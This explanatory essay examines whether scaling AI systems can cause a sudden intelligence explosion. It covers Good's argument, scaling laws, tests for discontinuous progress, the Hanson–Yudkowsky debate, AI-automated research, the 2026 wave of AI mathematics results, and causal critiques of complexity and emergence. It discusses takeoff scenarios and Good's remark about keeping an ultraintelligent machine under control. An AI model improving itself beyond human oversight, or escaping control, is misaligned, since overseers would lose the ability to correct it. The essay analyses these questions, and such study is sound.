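# Can Scaling Up AI Systems Cause a Sudden Intelligence Explosion?

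## The intelligence explosion idea and the terms it relies on

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems help design more capable AI systems, which then help design still more capable ones, so that capability rises faster and faster. "Capability" means how well a system performs tasks, as measured by a stated test or index. The idea is more than sixty years old. AI developers now face the related but broader question of whether making their systems larger and more complex could cause a sudden rise in capability, and whether anyone could tell what had caused it.

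There is no agreed threshold for how fast AI progress must be to count as an intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They say the definition still needs to be made measurable.

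### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good described the core of the idea in a 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. Good wrote that people could set a good enough machine to designing an even better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. Later authors quote the version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). That paper defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

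Good was partly answering B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine with human intelligence would be pointless, since there is an easier and more usual way to make human brains. Good accepted the economic argument but disagreed that the work would be pointless, because engineers who could build a machine with ordinary human abilities could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost.

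An ultraintelligent machine would by definition be a better designer than any person, but that alone doesn't imply an explosion. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that an explosion requires the step to repeat, with one system building a second, the second building a third, and so on, each better at AI research than the last. It also requires that progress not slow down as improvements get harder to find. If each new machine is twice as good at design but the next improvement is three times as hard to find, progress slows with every round, even though each machine is more capable than the one before. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow and did not consider this case. Economists have since modeled both the improvement in designers and the growing difficulty of the problems in growth equations, and much of the present dispute is about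 which effect is stronger.

Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but his argument doesn't depend on the date, because it is about what would happen once such a machine exists.

Three terms from the later literature are easy to confuse. *Recursive self-improvement* is the process in which AI systems help design more capable AI systems, which then contribute more to the next designs. Ord applies the term whether people still do almost all of the work or none of it, and whether the gains escalate or quickly fizzle out. An *intelligence explosion* is only one possible result of this process. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI passes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Writers call a takeoff "hard" if it is very short and "soft" if it is long, but neither term implies a particular cause.

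### How developers make a modern model

Good guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain a very large artificial neural network, which would learn from reward and punishment somewhat as a child does. Today's leading systems are built on such networks. A network of this type is a program with a huge number of adjustable values, called *parameters*. The program takes in text as numbers, combines them with the parameters through many layers of simple arithmetic, and outputs a probability for each possible next fragment of text (a "token", typically a short word or part of one).

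The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. In *pretraining*, the developer runs the network over an enormous body of text. At each point, the training program compares the network's prediction with the actual next token and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Any knowledge of grammar or chemistry that the network needs to predict text has to form in the parameters through these small corrections, because nobody programs it in. The *pretraining loss* is the network's remaining error on text outside the training data, and lower is better.

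A second stage uses *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts tasks, a grader (a person, another model or an automatic check) scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. Chan and colleagues note that recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied heavily on reinforcement learning, because a computer can quickly check attempts in those fields. In biology, by contrast, the check may take a slow and costly experiment.

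All of this requires *compute*, the amount of calculation used to train a model, run it, or carry out experiments. These uses share the same chips, so a company that uses more of them to serve customers has fewer for testing new training methods. A single large training run can now take three months or more.

What does a developer get for more compute? The usual answer is a *scaling law*, an empirical formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, data and compute. One common form is:

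L = E + a / N^α + b / D^β

Here L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. Researchers train many models of different sizes and choose the values of E, a, b, α and β that best fit the results. E is the part of the loss that remains however large the model and its training data become, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow, but slowly. If α were 0.3, for instance, multiplying the number of parameters by ten would halve the second term, and halving it again would take another factor of ten.

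Two features of the formula matter for the question of sudden jumps. First, it describes a smooth curve with diminishing returns, so a developer should expect loss to decline steadily with ever larger spending. Second, it is fitted to observations and not derived from a theory of intelligence. Researchers can use it to estimate the likely error of a larger model of the same type, but not to predict which tasks that model will be able to do or whether the curve continues far beyond the sizes already tested.

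Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. *Algorithmic efficiency* is the inverse of that compute, so it doubles when a new method reaches the same level with half as much. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements alone double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. At that rate, reaching today's capabilities would take about a sixth as much training compute in a year. Developers can also reduce the compute needed to run a finished model. That matters for the feedback argument in particular, because the same chips can then run more copies of an AI researcher at once.

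### Three possible sources of a sudden rise

A claim that AI will soon "explode" may rest on any of three ideas, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

One is scale, where developers keep the method largely the same and add parameters, data and compute until, at some size, the system can do things that smaller systems could not. Good's remark about doubling the cost is a claim of this type, but the paper gives no reason why a factor of two should separate ordinary attainments from superhuman ones.

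Another view is that what is missing is knowledge of how intelligence works, and that whoever finds it could build a far more capable system, perhaps without much more hardware. The Singularity Institute, an early research organization on the risks of advanced AI, took this position when it described AI as primarily a software problem, one it suspected would require new insight and not just faster chips. Good held a similar view about the first machine, whose designers would "need to understand more about the human brain or human thought or both".

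The rise can also come from feedback, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes the classic case as a loop in software alone, where AI designs better software, which leads to more capable AI, which designs better software again. AI could also speed up chip design and manufacture, but that loop depends on factories and takes years, whereas a company can use an improved model for research almost immediately. Chan and colleagues therefore concentrate on software.

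People often run the three together, partly because Good's paper does. In it, understanding yields the first machine, a little extra spending makes it superhuman, and feedback drives the improvement from there. A more substantive reason is that the three depend on one another. Automated researchers would presumably make progress by finding new insights, and they would need compute to test them. An insight, in turn, may help only at scale. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, brings large gains when training compute is high and fairly small ones when it is low. The effects of compute and software are also hard to separate historically, because both improved over the same years. Chan and colleagues warn that gains attributed to better software may have come from, or depended on, more compute.

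The distinction still matters in practice. If scale were sufficient, a company could produce the jump with today's methods and a large enough budget. If the jump requires new understanding, its timing depends on a discovery, and spending trends would give little warning of it. Feedback requires AI to take over enough of the research for its contribution to compound, but it doesn't require a critical size or a single great discovery.

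### From the 2008 debate to current practice

The dispute took its present form in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, or "go foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Yudkowsky held that a single AI project could pull far ahead of everyone else, because it could use the better AI it produced to produce still better AI. Hanson doubted that improvement could be so local. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to the public in 1968. Engelbart deliberately set out to build tools that would help his team build better tools. If tight loops and early insight were enough, his group should have advanced much faster than others.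 Instead it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, and its tools had not made it radically productive even at improving tools. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was weak, and that it differed from the human brain, which did take over, in how fast output turned back into input. Hanson accepted that growth can accelerate sharply, and counted up to three episodes in human history in which mutually improving tools had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. The two disagreed about how strong the loop would be inside one project. In a 2013 report Yudkowsky recast the issue in similar terms, as a question about the returns on reinvesting cognitive work.

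At the time neither side had an AI system that could do AI research. That has changed, and Chan and colleagues describe the loop as something companies are now building. They describe AI systems adding to the effective research workforce, which then produces better systems that add to it again. To estimate how large that workforce could be, they start from an estimate that OpenAI alone has the hardware to generate about ten trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the result is off by up to a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. The calculation assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would need no more computing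 power to run than current models do. It also measures the number of workers rather than their discoveries, and millions of researchers could duplicate one another's work or have to wait for the same chips. Chan and colleagues list several frictions that might hold the loop back, including diminishing returns, limited compute and data, tasks that resist automation, and slow steps such as long training runs. They call the evidence that the loop could overcome these frictions preliminary and sometimes mixed.

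Observers also disagree about whether the loop has begun. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, reports that some see the early stages of Good's process in today's AI-assisted research, while others see ordinary tool use, like the move from machine code to modern programming languages. The second view was easier to defend when AI did little more than complete lines of code. According to figures that Chan and colleagues cite, the share of Anthropic's R&D work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic measured this itself, and the figure doesn't show how much faster its research is progressing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) observes that the tasks hardest to automate take up more of the company's researchers' effort as other tasks are automated. If the remaining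 74% of Anthropic's work includes the steps that everything else has to wait for, automating the other 26% could bring its next model only slightly sooner.

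## What counts as a discontinuity

If AI-assisted research brings the next models sooner, people may call the result "fast", "explosive" or "discontinuous", often interchangeably. These terms can refer to at least four patterns of growth, and a record of AI capability over time can show one without the others.

*Fast growth* is a high rate of improvement compared with some reference period. It can follow a curve of any shape. Ord gives the example of a tenfold speed-up, in which AI advances as much each year as it would in a decade of human-only progress. The curve is the one people would have produced, compressed in time.

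*Growth faster than exponential* is a matter of shape. A quantity grows exponentially if it rises by the same percentage in every period, and faster than exponentially if the percentage itself keeps climbing without limit. Ord's illustration is a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern continued, the measure A would follow roughly

A = e^(0.05t²)

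where t is the time in months. After a year it would be more than a thousand times its starting value.

*Singular growth* reaches infinity at a finite date in the mathematical model. The curve 1/(T − t) is an example, since it rises without bound as time t approaches the date T. Ord's 10-20-30 curve is not singular, because it has a finite value at every date. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for singular growth in AI capability. That is much stricter than Chan and colleagues' definition, which any large enough AI-driven acceleration would meet. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. Those who use singular models usually think the model fits for a while and then breaks down.

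A *discontinuity* is a jump in a stated measure that is far larger than its earlier trend predicted. It can happen without an explosion. For example, a technology could improve by 5% a year for decades, double in performance overnight because of one invention, and then go back to improving by 5% a year.

### Two tests

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, needed a way to compare jumps in very different technologies. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, its researchers collected around ninety suggestions of technological changes that might have been discontinuous. Their measure, as *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes it, is how many years of progress at usual rates happened at once. For a trend that follows a straight line, this comes to:

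size of jump in years = (actual value − value the trend predicted) / (progress per year on the trend)

The project treats a jump of more than ten years as moderate and one of more than a hundred as large. Measuring in years lets researchers compare a jump in the speed of ships with one in the power of explosives. The weakness of this measure is that the "usual rates" depend on which earlier trend researchers choose. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in land speed records when it compared them with a single straight line, but it found jumps of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years when it divided the same records into several straight lines. Neither choice is obviously wrong, but a line through the whole history includes the periods of rapid progress in its slope, whereas a line through a slow period makes whatever comes next look abrupt.

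In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a different test, based on the world economy. In a slow takeoff, according to his definition as quoted by AI Impacts, world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. (Christiano adds that an eight-year doubling would likewise come before a two-year one.) Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year. The world economy now grows by around 3% a year and takes more than two decades to double, so even a "slow" takeoff involves faster global growth than anyone alive has seen. The philosopher Nick Bostrom instead classifies takeoffs by how long they last, with slow ones taking decades or centuries, moderate ones months or years, and fast ones minutes to days. A five-year takeoff could therefore be slow by Christiano's definition and moderate by Bostrom's.

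Christiano's test concerns the order of two events, and some dramatic paths pass it. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* considers AI that can replace human workers perfectly and whose output triples every year. Say that people produce 100 units a year throughout, and that AI starts at 1.2 units:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth of total over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | – |
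| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

The first one-year doubling runs from year 4 to year 5. In the four years before it, output grows by a factor of 1.98, just short of doubling. If human output also rises by 2% a year, the four-year doubling comes first and the takeoff counts as slow. Yet someone living through it would see growth go from ordinary to unheard-of within about three years. AI output triples steadily throughout the table, without any jump, but at first it is too small to notice in the total.

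Growth can be slow in this sense even if it reaches infinity in finite time. An economy that followed the curve 1/(T − t) would double between eight and four years before T, again between four and two years before, and again between two years and one year before. The four-year doubling ends before the one-year doubling begins, even though the curve reaches infinity at T.

The test also works only if economic output is a reasonable guide to AI capability. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* questions this, saying it is hard to come up with a plausible scenario in which AI progress shows up in world output well before AI becomes superintelligent. Companies need time to adopt a new system, and a laboratory might keep its best one for its own research. A large jump in capability could therefore not appear in economic figures until much later.

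### Speed and continuity

*Takeoff*, a textbook chapter on the subject, treats speed and continuity as separate questions and describes continuity as a measure of "surprise". All four combinations are possible. If a system's score doubled every month for a year and then kept doing so for another year, progress in the second year would be very fast but continuous, since anyone could have extrapolated it from the first. A technology that improves by 5% a year apart from one sudden doubling is slow and discontinuous. By the AI Impacts measure, the jump equals about 14 years of progress, the time a doubling takes at 5% a year.

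The chapter is less careful when it associates slow takeoff with linear or exponential growth and fast takeoff with growth faster than exponential. Exponential growth that doubles every week is in practice faster than growth whose annual rate rises from 1% to 2% over a century, even though only the second is faster than exponential.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes a sudden jump in capability from a sudden increase in how fast capability improves. It reads Bostrom's picture of takeoff as having two such increases, the first when AI can do every cognitive task that a person can and the second when AI does most of the work of improving itself. In the essay's alternative, AI that speeds up research a little comes before AI that speeds it up a lot, so progress accelerates gradually. If the research is equally difficult in both cases, the gradual version reaches human-level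 AI sooner because the acceleration begins earlier.

The essay concludes that self-improvement alone doesn't imply a discontinuity. Both sides in the debate largely agree that progress would be very rapid once AI exceeded people at every relevant task, but they disagree about how AI would get there. A discontinuity would also require that systems slightly below some level of capability make a few improvements and then stall, while systems slightly above it keep improving. This separate claim about intelligence or AI research needs its own evidence.

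### How the choice of scale changes the verdict

All of these tests require capability to be measured as a number, and there is no agreed way to do that. Ord points out that even an agreed ranking of every AI system from least to most intelligent wouldn't show whether the gap between the third and fourth systems is larger than the gap between the first and second.

Chess shows how much the choice of measure matters. Players and programs have Elo ratings based on their results. An Elo rating is a logarithm of the player's strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one will beat the other. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 800 means a hundred to one. Ord notes that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, which some papers contrast with the exponential progress in other fields. The same improvement is exponential when measured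 in odds.

This affects the test for a jump. In a made-up example, a program starts level with a fixed opponent, gains 100 Elo points a year for four years, and then gains 400 in the fifth year.

| Year | Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Share of games won (ignoring draws) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 2 | 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 3 | 300 | 5.6 to 1 | 85% |
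| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 5 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

In Elo, the trend predicted a lead of 500 points in year 5. The actual lead is 300 points higher, or three years of progress at the usual rate, well short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires. The odds rose from 1 to 10 over the previous four years, or 2.25 a year, so a straight line through the first and last of those values predicts about 12 in year 5. The actual figure of 100 is 39 years ahead of that line. Fitting an exponential curve to the odds gives three years again, so part of the disagreement comes from fitting a poor trend. But with only a few noisy data points, it often isn't clear which trend is the poor one. On the last scale, the share of games won, there is no jump. The share had risen by about ten percentage points a year and rises by eight in year 5, a slight slowdown.

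Accuracy has a ceiling, like the share of games won, and Ord uses it to show that even an infinity may be an effect of the scale used. Engineers often describe reliability by the mean time between failures. A system that gets 90% of its tasks right fails once in ten tasks on average. At 99% it fails once in a hundred, and at 99.9% once in a thousand. If its accuracy reached 100% on some date, the time between failures would become infinite. A plot of the time between failures would show singular growth, while a plot of accuracy would show a curve reaching 100%. Ord borrows a distinction from physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at its outer boundary, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the coordinates and not from the black hole.

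METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take people. Ord thinks this measure, one of the most widely used for AI progress, is somewhat like the time between failures. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the type of task tested, mostly routine professional computer work. A system with an infinite time horizon might still learn from new experience less efficiently than a person, and a later system might do the same tasks with far less compute.

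Some conclusions still hold after a change of scale. If a measure goes to infinity by a certain date, its logarithm does too, so a researcher looking for singular growth doesn't have to choose between Elo and odds. Findings of faster-than-exponential growth depend more on the scale. Ord's 10-20-30 curve grows faster than exponentially, but its logarithm, 0.05t², grows more slowly than any exponential. Two people could therefore look at the same systems and disagree about whether progress was faster than exponential, without either having made a mistake. If one of the measures has a ceiling, as accuracy does, even singular growth may not carry over from one to the other.

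Singular growth is the more robust property, but it is harder to observe than a jump above trend because it depends on the whole future course of the curve. Ord shows that without strong assumptions about the curve's form, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out singular growth. A jump above trend can be measured soon after it happens, once people have agreed on a scale and a trend.

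### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics provides the clearest recent candidate for a jump. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved. AI produced a wave of results in the second half of 2026. In the six months to early December, 32 of the 100 problems were resolved, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. The AI results included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed and arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved it on November 20 with internal Claude models.

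By the AI Impacts measure, this is a discontinuity. Fewer than 32 resolutions in 34 years is an average of less than one a year, so six months brought more than 34 years of progress at the usual rate. At the record year's pace, the same results would have taken eight years, which is under the project's threshold of ten, but the average is the fairer comparison because it better reflects the trend. The change looks like a sudden increase in the rate of progress rather than a single jump, since the results came over several months. If the recent pace continued, the list would run out within about a year, and the count would stop rising however capable AI became.

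The number of solved problems jumped, but a jump in output doesn't imply a jump in ability. Suppose the difficulty of 100 open problems is spread evenly from 60 to 160 on some scale, and people have already solved nearly everything easier. An AI system's ability starts at zero and rises by five points a month. For a year it solves none of the problems, so an observer who watches only the count sees no progress. Then it starts to solve five a month, or 30 in half a year, even though its ability is still rising at the same speed.

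Something like this clearly did happen, because AI was improving quickly at mathematics well before the count of open problems solved began to rise. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* project, high school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, but by the end of 2025 AI was solving extremely hard problems written for top human experts. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) puts the tipping point in July 2025, when several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. Those problems had known answers, so solving them did not add to the count. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported in June that the best model got six or seven of ten problems right on a test of research-level mathematics.

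These results don't establish that ability rose at a constant speed. They come from different tests, and there is no scale for comparing the distance from high school mathematics to the Olympiad with the distance from the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis. Few mathematicians had expected even the Olympiad results so soon, according to Quanta Magazine. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that its unreleased model Astra had solved ten major open problems, thezvi wrote in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that it was unclear how big a jump the model was over its predecessors in mathematics. Ability may have jumped as well as crossed a threshold, but the number of problems solved isn't enough to tell.

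Output also depends on how many problems someone tries. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes OpenAI's release of October 6, which contained results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems the company had given its model. The model solved 63% of the 372 completely and special cases of another 27%. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro compute, which the paper very roughly estimates at $100 to $1,000. A mathematician may spend years on one major problem and can't try 4,000. Part of the jump therefore comes from the low price of an attempt, which would have raised the count even if the model had been no better than a good human specialist.

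The success rate of about 9% in that release fits the idea of a threshold fairly well. The model had become able to solve some open problems, but most were still too hard for it. An earlier OpenAI announcement had given a rate of 45%, so such percentages may depend heavily on which problems a company chooses. AI doesn't seem to have solved only one easy type of problem, such as those that a single counterexample settles. Counterexamples made up 21% of the October results. In djbinder's count of the top 300 problems, they were a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

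Counting only complete solutions makes progress look more abrupt than it was. The Riemann hypothesis states that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on the center line of a vertical strip. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in thin regions along the strip's edges, which narrow farther up. The October release included a proof that there are no zeros in the outer eighth of the strip on either side. The mathematician Frank Calegari called this a strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the full hypothesis. A count of solved problems includes only the full proof, which followed six weeks later, while a measure with partial credit would have included both results.

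A laboratory could distinguish a jump in ability from steady progress past a threshold by giving successive models the same problems, ranging from school exercises to open questions, with equal compute per attempt and credit for partial results. If each model got a little further up the range than the last, the wave of solutions in 2026 would look like steady progress reaching problems that people had left unsolved. If one model got much further than its predecessors' trend predicted, ability would have jumped, at least on the laboratory's scale of difficulty.

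## What counts as a causal account

If a laboratory found that one of its models had jumped far above the trend, it still wouldn't know why. A new model typically has more parameters, training data and compute than the last one, as well as a better training method, and a chart of its scores can't show which of these caused the jump.

People can often predict a change without being able to explain it. A falling barometer often signals a storm, because low air pressure both moves the needle and brings the storm. Pushing the needle down by hand won't bring rain. Similarly, a line through past test scores may forecast next year's score well without showing whether a bigger budget would raise it.

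### The interventionist test

The philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, among others, define a cause by what would happen if it were changed. Roughly, X is a cause of Y if altering X, with the other causes of Y held fixed, would alter Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* calls a suitable change an *intervention* and sets out Woodward's conditions for one. The intervention must override whatever normally determines X and must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. It must also share no cause with Y that affects Y by such a route, and it must leave Y's other causes as they were. A drug trial without a placebo violates these conditions, since patients may recover because they expect to. A laboratory also violates them if it assigns its best engineers to its largest model and attributes the result to the model's size, because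 the engineers' skill may have contributed.

An intervention doesn't have to be practical. Nobody can alter the moon's gravity, but Newton's theory predicts exactly how the tides would change if someone did. Similarly, it makes sense to ask what would have happened in 2026 with half the compute, even though we can't rerun the year.

A causal account of a jump in capability must include the factor that changed, how it raised capability, the size of its effect, and what would have happened without it.

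The size of the effect is harder to state than it seems. Suppose that a company has always used the same training method with more and more compute, and that its trend predicts a score of 60 for the next model. The model scores 80. It used ten times as much compute as the last one, but also a new method. To find out what each contributed, the company trains the missing combinations (the scores are invented):

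| | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Old compute | 50 | 55 |
| Ten times the compute | 60 | 80 |

The new method adds 5 points at the old level of compute and 20 at the higher level. The extra compute adds 10 points with the old method and 25 with the new one. Of the total rise of 30 points, 15 appear only when the company makes both changes, so there is no single answer to what share of the rise was "due to compute". An effect is a difference between two stated cases in stated circumstances, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also defines it.

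It can also be hard to tell what would have happened without the factor, because something else may take its place. Some traits have a backup group of genes that becomes active if the usual group fails. Disabling the usual genes then leaves the trait unchanged, even though they had been producing it, so a geneticist has to keep the backup inactive to see what the usual genes do. Similarly, a company without its new training method might have found another that was nearly as good. In that case, the method would explain how this model got its abilities, but a similar jump would have happened without it.

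An experiment can identify a cause without revealing the mechanism. Many drug trials, for example, show that a drug works without showing how. Knowing the mechanism matters most for extrapolation. Small models of natural phenomena often fail to "scale up", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, because processes missing from the model become important at full size. A developer who knows only that the last tenfold increase in compute helped has the same problem when predicting the effect of the next one.

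### Complexity and the waking network

Some people have suggested that a system will become intelligent once it is complex enough. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge made a well-known suggestion of this type in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He listed four ways superhuman intelligence might arise, one of which was that large computer networks and their users might "wake up" as a single superhumanly intelligent entity.

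Vinge counted the network's users as part of the system. He thought computers of the time would have broken down under their own complexity without the help administrators got from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. Faster connections and larger archives would let such groups do more. This is a plausible mechanism for better group problem-solving, since the users are already intelligent. It doesn't explain how a group would turn into one superhuman mind, or at what size. Elsewhere in the essay, Vinge doubts that more of the same kind of thinking would be enough. He suggests that a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years wouldn't reach any human insight, though a cleverly rewired one might.

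The Internet has since grown from millions of users to billions without becoming superhumanly intelligent. This is only weak evidence against Vinge's idea, because he didn't say how complex a network would have to be, so a supporter can always reply that the Internet isn't complex enough yet.

It is also unclear what making a network "more complex" would involve. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis mentions a list of 31 definitions of complexity. An engineer could add computers, links between them or users, or fill the disks with random data, and each change would have different results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some statisticians and epidemiologists consider such causal claims unclear until someone specifies the change. Some of the changes could do harm. Modis cites the biologist Stuart Kauffman,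 who argued that beyond a certain density, further links make a network less able to adapt.

### Emergence

A related claim is that intelligence is "emergent". A property is *emergent* if a whole system has it but its parts do not. For example, a language model can translate French, though none of its parameters can do so alone.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Futility of Emergence*, argued that "emergence" names a result without explaining it. He had no objection to saying that one thing "emerges from" another if a specific model follows. For example, gravity arises from the curvature of spacetime, and physicists can use the equations of general relativity to calculate orbits. By contrast, people who learn only that intelligence is "emergent" can't make any new predictions about minds, and they have no model whose parts they could change to see what follows. Taken literally, the usual definition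 also covers everything above the level of quarks, so it would apply equally to a network that can translate and to one that can't.

In *Say Not "Complexity"*, Yudkowsky makes the same complaint about people who expected the Internet to wake up when it became "sufficiently complex". He and a colleague used to say "magic" for any step they didn't understand, to remind themselves that they still had to explain it.

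Philosophers who use the term reply that it can describe how knowledge of the parts relates to knowledge of the whole. Mark Bedau's *Weak Emergence* (1997) calls a property weakly emergent if it follows from the behavior of the parts, but only a step-by-step simulation can show that it does. An example comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules about their neighbors. One starting pattern of five cells keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles down, which people found out by running it. The position of a planet around a lone star isn't weakly emergent, because astronomers can calculate it for any date without working through the dates in between.

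Bedau's definition therefore doesn't cover everything, and it has testable consequences. If a model's abilities were weakly emergent, developers could discover them only by training the model. A reliable shortcut for predicting those abilities would refute the claim that they are weakly emergent.

David Chalmers draws the line differently in *Strong and Weak Emergence* (2006). A weakly emergent fact is unexpected given the rules for the parts, while a strongly emergent fact can't be deduced from the facts about the parts, even in principle. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the one clear case of strong emergence. Capability isn't a plausible candidate, because a computer produces every answer by arithmetic that a patient enough person could follow. An ability that emerges in a language model is therefore at most weakly emergent. A developer may learn from that label how hard the ability is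 to predict, but not what to change to produce it, so on that point Yudkowsky's objection stands.

### A trillion random parameters

Size is much easier to define than complexity, but size alone can't explain what a network can do. A trained language model with a trillion parameters takes up the same memory, and does the same number of calculations for each token, as a network of the same design that still has the random values with which training starts. The trained network can write a working program. The untrained one gives every token in its vocabulary roughly the same probability, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens it would pick the right one about once in 100,000 tries.

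Complexity in its strict mathematical sense can't explain it either. Yudkowsky's *Complexity and Intelligence* defines the *Kolmogorov complexity* of a pattern as the size of the shortest program that produces it. If the random values came from a truly random physical process, that program would have to contain nearly the whole list, which is trillions of bits long. If they came from an ordinary random-number generator, a few lines of code and a starting number would reproduce them all. Switching from the physical process to the generator would cut the network's complexity by a factor of perhaps a billion, but the network would be just as useless.

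A trained network's ability depends on how its parameter values are arranged, and training finds one of the rare arrangements that work. If someone shuffled the parameters, the network would have the same size and the same values, but its output would be gibberish. Training finds a working arrangement by learning regularities in the data, so the computation helps only if the data contain regularities to learn. If a developer trained the network on the same text with the same compute, but with all the words in random order, the network could learn how common each word is but nothing about grammar or chemistry.

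Size is a cause even though it isn't sufficient by itself, just as oxygen alone doesn't start a fire but removing it puts the fire out. If a developer trains a small network and a large one in the same way on plenty of data, the large one usually predicts better. By the interventionist test, the improvement is an effect of size, with training as a necessary background condition. Researchers have competing theories of why the larger network learns more.

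### The law of accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil offers a fuller account in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which presents his "law of accelerating returns" as a theory of why technology and evolution progress exponentially. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) attributes this progress to feedback, in which each stage uses the more capable methods that the last stage produced. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also invest more in it, which raises the rate of exponential growth. When one approach reaches its limits, another replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes.

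Kurzweil supports this with the computing speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Speed per $1,000 doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

This account has a factor and a mechanism, and it suggests an experiment in which chip designers restricted to ten-year-old design tools should make slower progress. But the 49 machines don't show how strong the loop is, because the same curve could appear if better tools helped a great deal, or if they helped only a little while investment grew quickly.

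Feedback doesn't determine the shape of the curve either. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) argues that natural growth follows an S-curve, where the rate of growth depends both on how much growth has already happened and on how much remains before a ceiling. An S-curve contains the same feedback as an exponential and looks almost identical at first. When it has reached 10% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is only about 11% higher. Halfway up, the exponential is twice as high. Even exponential growth doesn't imply a discontinuity. Kurzweil writes that growth rates will remain finite and that progress will appear to break with the past only from the limited perspective of people today.

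Kurzweil also appeals to a much longer history, in which milestones from the origin of life to the Internet come closer and closer together. A central graph in his 2005 book uses data that Modis collected, and Modis lists their weaknesses. One source timeline came without dates, so Modis added them himself. Another consisted of Modis's own guesses, and some of the data came from a class assignment that a biology professor posted online.

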